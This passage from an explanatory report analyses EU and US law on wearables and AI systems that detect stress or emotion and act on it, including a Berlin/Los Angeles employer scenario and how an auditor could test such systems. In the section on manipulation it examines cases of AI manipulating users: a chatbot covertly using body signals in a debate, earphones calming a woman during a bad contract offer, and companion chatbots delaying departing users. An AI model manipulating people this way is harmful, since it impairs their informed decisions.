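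The system must also be AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude simple automation such as out-of-office emails and rule-based replies. This exclusion could matter for EarStreAM, which detects stress with fixed thresholds and uses a language model only to write the meditation. Its makers could argue that the stress detector isn't AI. A regulator might well reply that the earphone is one system and contains a language model. The makers of the 2026 smart ring couldn't argue this, because it uses a neural network for detection.

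The Act classes emotion recognition systems as "high-risk" unless it bans them. Their providers will have to manage risks, document the design, build in logging and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* gives the new date for the Act's list of high-risk uses, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, describes a 12-month delay for AI in regulated products.

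| EU rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on inferring emotions at work or in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A mood-reading watch that reaches the market before December 2027 can remain exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, so the delay could last much longer than 16 months for some products. The Commission's classification guidelines are also still a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* says the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

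### Whether stress is an emotion

The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban is meant to address the imbalance of power in these places and covers only inferences from biometric data. The ban applies both to companies that sell such systems and to employers that use them, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that it extends to virtual workplaces. A call centre may analyse its customers' voices for anger, which is a high-risk use, but may not analyse its agents' voices in the same way.

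The Act's preamble lists emotions such as anger, embarrassment and excitement, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Stress is on neither list. A maker could argue that it belongs with fatigue, since a stress score is often little more than a measure of HRV. But the Commission wants "emotion" read broadly, and it warns that companies can't avoid the rules by calling an emotion an "attitude". Calling stress "strain" or "activation" probably wouldn't avoid them either.

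The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exclude general monitoring of stress levels at work from the medical and safety exception to the ban on emotion recognition. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) reports that, under the same narrow reading, a system that detects burnout or depression at work remains prohibited. An exception is needed only where a ban would otherwise apply, so the Commission evidently assumes that inferring stress from the body is emotion recognition.

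That is the safest assumption for an employer, although the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. These devices are poor at recognizing emotions, but the definition depends on a system's purpose, so a detector that often mistakes excitement for stress is still covered.

The medical exception is narrow because the Commission takes therapeutic use to mean the use of medical devices with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. HRD's trade article *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* suggests that employers could look for stress or burnout in dangerous places such as construction sites if this is directly tied to employees' well-being, but that is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position. An employer has a better argument if the aim is to prevent an accident, for example by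 detecting panic in a crane operator.

HRD also reports that the Commission permits employees to use emotion recognition for personal training if the data don't reach human resources staff and can't affect appraisals or promotion. Someone could practise a difficult conversation this way. It is less clear that an earphone monitoring its wearer through the working day counts as training.

### Who has to tell the wearer

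Since August 2026, deployers of an emotion recognition system have had to inform the people exposed to it, including children, by the time they are first exposed. As one example, the Commission describes a message shown before a computer game starts, telling players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. The duty also applies when software analyses a recording later. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), fines for breaching the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

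The Commission reads the Act as requiring deployers to disclose that the system is operating, but not why, so a message as short as "This app detects your emotions" could be enough. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, seems to ask for slightly more in *Sistemi UI za biometrično kategorizacijo in prepoznavanje čustev*, which tells deployers to explain how the system operates. Neither reading clearly requires deployers to disclose the target state, or even that the system will try to change the person's arousal.

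People who wear their own ring may not even get that message. The duty to inform falls on deployers, and the Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The ring's maker is a provider, and it becomes a deployer only if it also uses the system under its own authority. A maker that analyses its customers' data on its own servers might be a deployer, because the Commission looks at who decides why and how to use a system. A maker that sells the ring and never receives the data probably isn't, so nobody would have a duty under this rule to inform the wearer, although the maker would still have duties under data protection and consumer law.

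A separate rule requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with AI. It would apply to a chatbot such as Wei and colleagues' MEM-STRESS, but it requires disclosure only of the AI, not of the sensors or the pulse data. It is less clear whether a calming earphone "interacts" with its wearer. The Commission requires an exchange in both directions, says that physical actions can count as input and excludes systems that only collect data passively. An earphone that reads a pulse and plays a spoken meditation in response falls somewhere between interaction and passive collection.

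The European Commission approved the text of these guidelines on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The Commission's page for the final text, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

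### Changing arousal without naming an emotion

Some loops never estimate an emotion. The music player that Janssen and colleagues built chose songs by their effect on finger temperature, and the racing game adjusted its difficulty in response to peaks in skin conductance. If a system is meant only to change a bodily signal, it arguably infers no emotion, and neither the high-risk duties nor the duty to inform would apply. The rules would then be stricter for a watch that tells its owner "you seem sad" than for one that calms its owner without saying so.

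Advertising may close part of this gap, because regulators judge a system's purpose partly by what its maker says in instructions and promotional material. A company that promises to detect and relieve anxiety will find it hard to claim that its system only measures temperature. The gap is wider for a company that makes no such promise.

The ban on harmful manipulation doesn't require emotion recognition, so it could cover these loops, but only when all of its conditions are met. Two cases from earlier sections show how hard they are to meet: the chatbot that secretly used body data in a debate, and the imagined earphones that calmed a woman while her manager offered her a worse contract.

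| Condition | Debating chatbot | Earphones and contract |
|---|---|---|
| The AI uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably, since it hid its use of the signals | Possibly, since she couldn't notice the changes in her music |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, since it also gave arguments | Yes, if being calm made her miss what was wrong |
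| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | No, only opinions changed | Yes, if she would have refused |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | No | Depends on how bad the contract is |

The word "effect" matters for systems that learn from a reward, because it means the ban can apply even if the developer didn't intend the distortion. The Act's preamble also covers techniques that people know about but can't resist, which brings the law closer to Klenk's view of manipulation than to the view that manipulation must be hidden. But the ban protects decisions, so secretly calming someone who has nothing to decide would seldom breach it, even if it was disrespectful.

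Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to prove. The companion chatbots kept departing users for less than a minute and a half longer, which is hardly significant harm on one occasion but might be for someone who loses sleep to the app every night. An authority would also have to show that the technique caused the harm. One user's history can't show what that user would have done otherwise, so the authority would need to compare many users, which usually only the company can do. Fines for breaches can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, so an authority will want strong evidence before it acts.

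### Stress scores as health data

A system that the AI Act doesn't ban may still break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The GDPR gives health data special protection. A company can process this data only on limited grounds, which for a consumer wearable normally means the user's explicit consent. The company must also tell users why it is collecting the data, and it can't freely reuse data collected for meditations to target advertising.

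The GDPR's preamble counts information about a person's physiological state as health data. In 2024 the Court of Justice held in *Lindenapotheke* that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when the medicines need no prescription. A record of someone's stress over several months seems at least as revealing. The case is weaker for a single pulse reading, but a company that uses one to estimate stress should assume the stricter rules for health data apply.

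The GDPR protects the wearer's information better than the wearer's state of mind. An earphone that processes pulse data on the device and deletes it within minutes meets much of what the GDPR requires for storage and sharing, but it could still calm the wearer at the wrong moment.

### When a calming device becomes a medical device

In the EU and the US, whether a product is a medical device depends largely on its maker's stated purpose. A wristband sold to treat an anxiety disorder is normally a medical device, so its maker needs evidence that it is safe and works. The same wristband normally isn't a medical device if it is sold to help people relax.

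The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in its guidance on general wellness products, revised in January 2026, that it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against low-risk products that make only wellness claims, such as claims about stress management. The revised guidance also gives makers more freedom to sell non-invasive sensors that estimate values such as heart rate variability, provided they don't offer the results for diagnosis or treatment.

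Many calming wearables can therefore go on sale in the US without the FDA checking whether they calm anyone. The Federal Trade Commission can act against false advertising, but usually after people have bought the product. A vibrating wristband should qualify as low-risk quite easily. An electrical stimulator probably wouldn't, because the FDA lists a nerve-stimulating device sold to improve memory as an example of a product that is not low-risk. SONA, the ear stimulator described earlier, could need FDA review even if its maker promised only relaxation.

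The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter about feedback loops. It puts a treatment device in its highest risk class if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient, and it names closed-loop systems as an example. A stimulator that measured a migraine patient's HRV and set its own dose could fall into this class. The rule makes sense because nobody would catch a wrong reading before it affected the next dose. But it applies only to devices with a medical purpose, so a maker can avoid it by promising relaxation instead of treatment.

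Medical status also affects duties under the AI Act. AI in a regulated product is high-risk if the product needs an independent conformity assessment, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A medical claim could therefore qualify a stress detector for the workplace exception but also bring a second set of duties in 2028.

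### Health and neural data in US states

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, is the US law that fits these devices best. It covers vital signs, measurements of bodily functions and health information that a company infers from other data. Companies need consent to collect more than the requested service requires, and consumers can sue. It doesn't protect people acting as employees, so it wouldn't help workers whose employer provides the device. Nevada has a similar law, but it doesn't let consumers sue.

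Several states have added rules on neural data, but these mostly miss the commonest sensors:

- California has treated neural data as sensitive since 2025. Its definition covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system but excludes information inferred from non-neural data.
- Colorado also includes the peripheral nervous system, but its rule applies to data used or intended for identifying people.
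- Connecticut's rule, in force since July 2026, covers only the central nervous system.
- Montana extended its genetic privacy law to neural data in October 2025.

An EEG headband clearly measures neural activity, but a pulse sensor measures blood flow and a skin sensor measures sweat, even though nerves control both. A company could argue that a stress score based on pulse or sweat is inferred from non-neural information and so falls outside California's definition of neural data. These laws would then protect EEG data, which fewer calming devices use than pulse or skin data.

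Since August 2025, Illinois has barred licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. The ban could stop a therapist from using a system like UbiMyTherapist, whether the data came from the client's brain, wrist or words.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. The recommendation is broader than the state laws and also covers other body data that can reveal mental states. It advises against non-therapeutic use in children and warns against monitoring employees' productivity. It calls for explicit consent and for stronger regulation of products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction, which would address the problem of a feedback loop more directly than most privacy law does. It isn't binding and no inspector enforces it, so its influence depends on whether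 governments write it into their own laws.

### One earphone in Germany and California

Suppose a company with offices in Berlin and Los Angeles offers its staff an earphone like EarStreAM. Using it is voluntary, and the company receives no individual scores.

The company should assume that the AI Act bans using the earphone in Berlin. It infers stress from the wearer's pulse at work, and the exception for medical or safety reasons doesn't cover general well-being. Making the earphone voluntary doesn't help, because the ban has no exception for consent. Keeping the scores from managers is good practice and might support the argument about personal training, but that would be a weak basis for buying 500 earphones.

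The ban could also affect the earphone's maker, because it covers placing a system on the market for the specific purpose of inferring emotions at work. Selling the earphone as a tool for office workers is therefore riskier than selling it to the public. If the company's worldwide turnover were €1 billion, the maximum fine for breaching the ban would be €70 million.

Even if a court decided that stress is not an emotion, the company would face two more legal constraints in Berlin. Works councils, which represent German employees, have a say over any technology that can monitor staff. The GDPR would also require valid consent to the use of health data, and such consent is hard to obtain from people who depend on the company for their pay.

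In Los Angeles, the company could probably go ahead. California's main privacy law has no comparable ban, and a 2025 bill that would have restricted emotion recognition at work, AB 1221, did not pass that year. But the privacy law protects employees of larger businesses, so the company would have to tell staff what it collects and why. It would probably also have to assess the risks before starting, because state rules in force since January 2026 cover software that infers employees' health from systematic observation. Federal disability law limits medical examinations of employees, but allows voluntary ones in a health programme if the employer keeps the results confidential.

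| | Berlin | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company offer the earphone? | Probably not | Probably, if it is voluntary |
| Does employees' consent make it lawful? | No | It helps, alongside notice and confidentiality |
| Does the maker need medical approval? | Not for relaxation alone | Not for relaxation alone |
| Who can check? | AI Act and data protection authorities, works council | State privacy agency, attorney general |

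The company could offer a lawful version in both cities by removing the stress detector and letting employees start the meditation themselves. Current evidence suggests employees would lose little, since the trials by Schwerdtfeger and colleagues found no clear improvement in how people felt when a sensor chose the timing.

### What an auditor would need

Once the high-risk duties apply, providers will have to give EU authorities the technical documentation and, where necessary, access to the data used to train and test the system. Authorities can ask for the source code if other methods of checking are not enough. Systems must also record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

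The documentation must state what the system is designed to optimise. This is probably the most useful requirement for a loop that learns, because it should reveal whether the reward is a lower pulse, a better mood or more time in the app. An auditor would still have to check that the stated reward matches the one in the code. The target state needs the same check, and there should be a record of who can change it. An earphone that aims for the wearer's resting pulse raises different questions if an employer can lower the target before a pay negotiation.

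The logs should connect each reading to the action that followed and to the next reading. To show whether the actions helped, the system would also need to hold some back at random, as in a micro-randomized trial. Here is an invented example:

| Time | Pulse | Action | Pulse five minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | 81 | Meditation | 74 |
| 14:40 | 81 | None, held back at random | 76 |

If these figures were averages over many occasions, the meditation would account for only two beats of the seven-beat drop in pulse. The auditor should make the same comparison for how users say they feel.

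Such a test is feasible for a company with many users. Suppose that it holds back one action in ten and wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. It needs about

7.84 / (0.1² × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 8,700 occasions.

With 1,000 users and one occasion each per day, the experiment takes about nine days, or roughly two weeks if only 60% of users answer the questions. An employer with 50 earphones would need most of a year. The AI Act doesn't clearly require such an experiment, and users would have to agree to it. Without one, however, an authority has to take the benefit largely on trust.

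It is harder to audit whether these systems harm users' decisions, because a log of pulse readings and meditation sessions doesn't record what users signed or bought. An auditor could compare users' choices with and without the system's interventions, but would have to collect more private information than the system needs to work. A laboratory test with volunteers and made-up contracts would be less intrusive.

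EU market surveillance authorities can also buy products without revealing who they are, and take them apart. This works well for a wristband that follows a fixed rule, because every copy behaves the same way. But a system that has spent six months learning what affects one user's arousal will behave differently from a new one, so the auditor would need that user's learned settings as well as the device.
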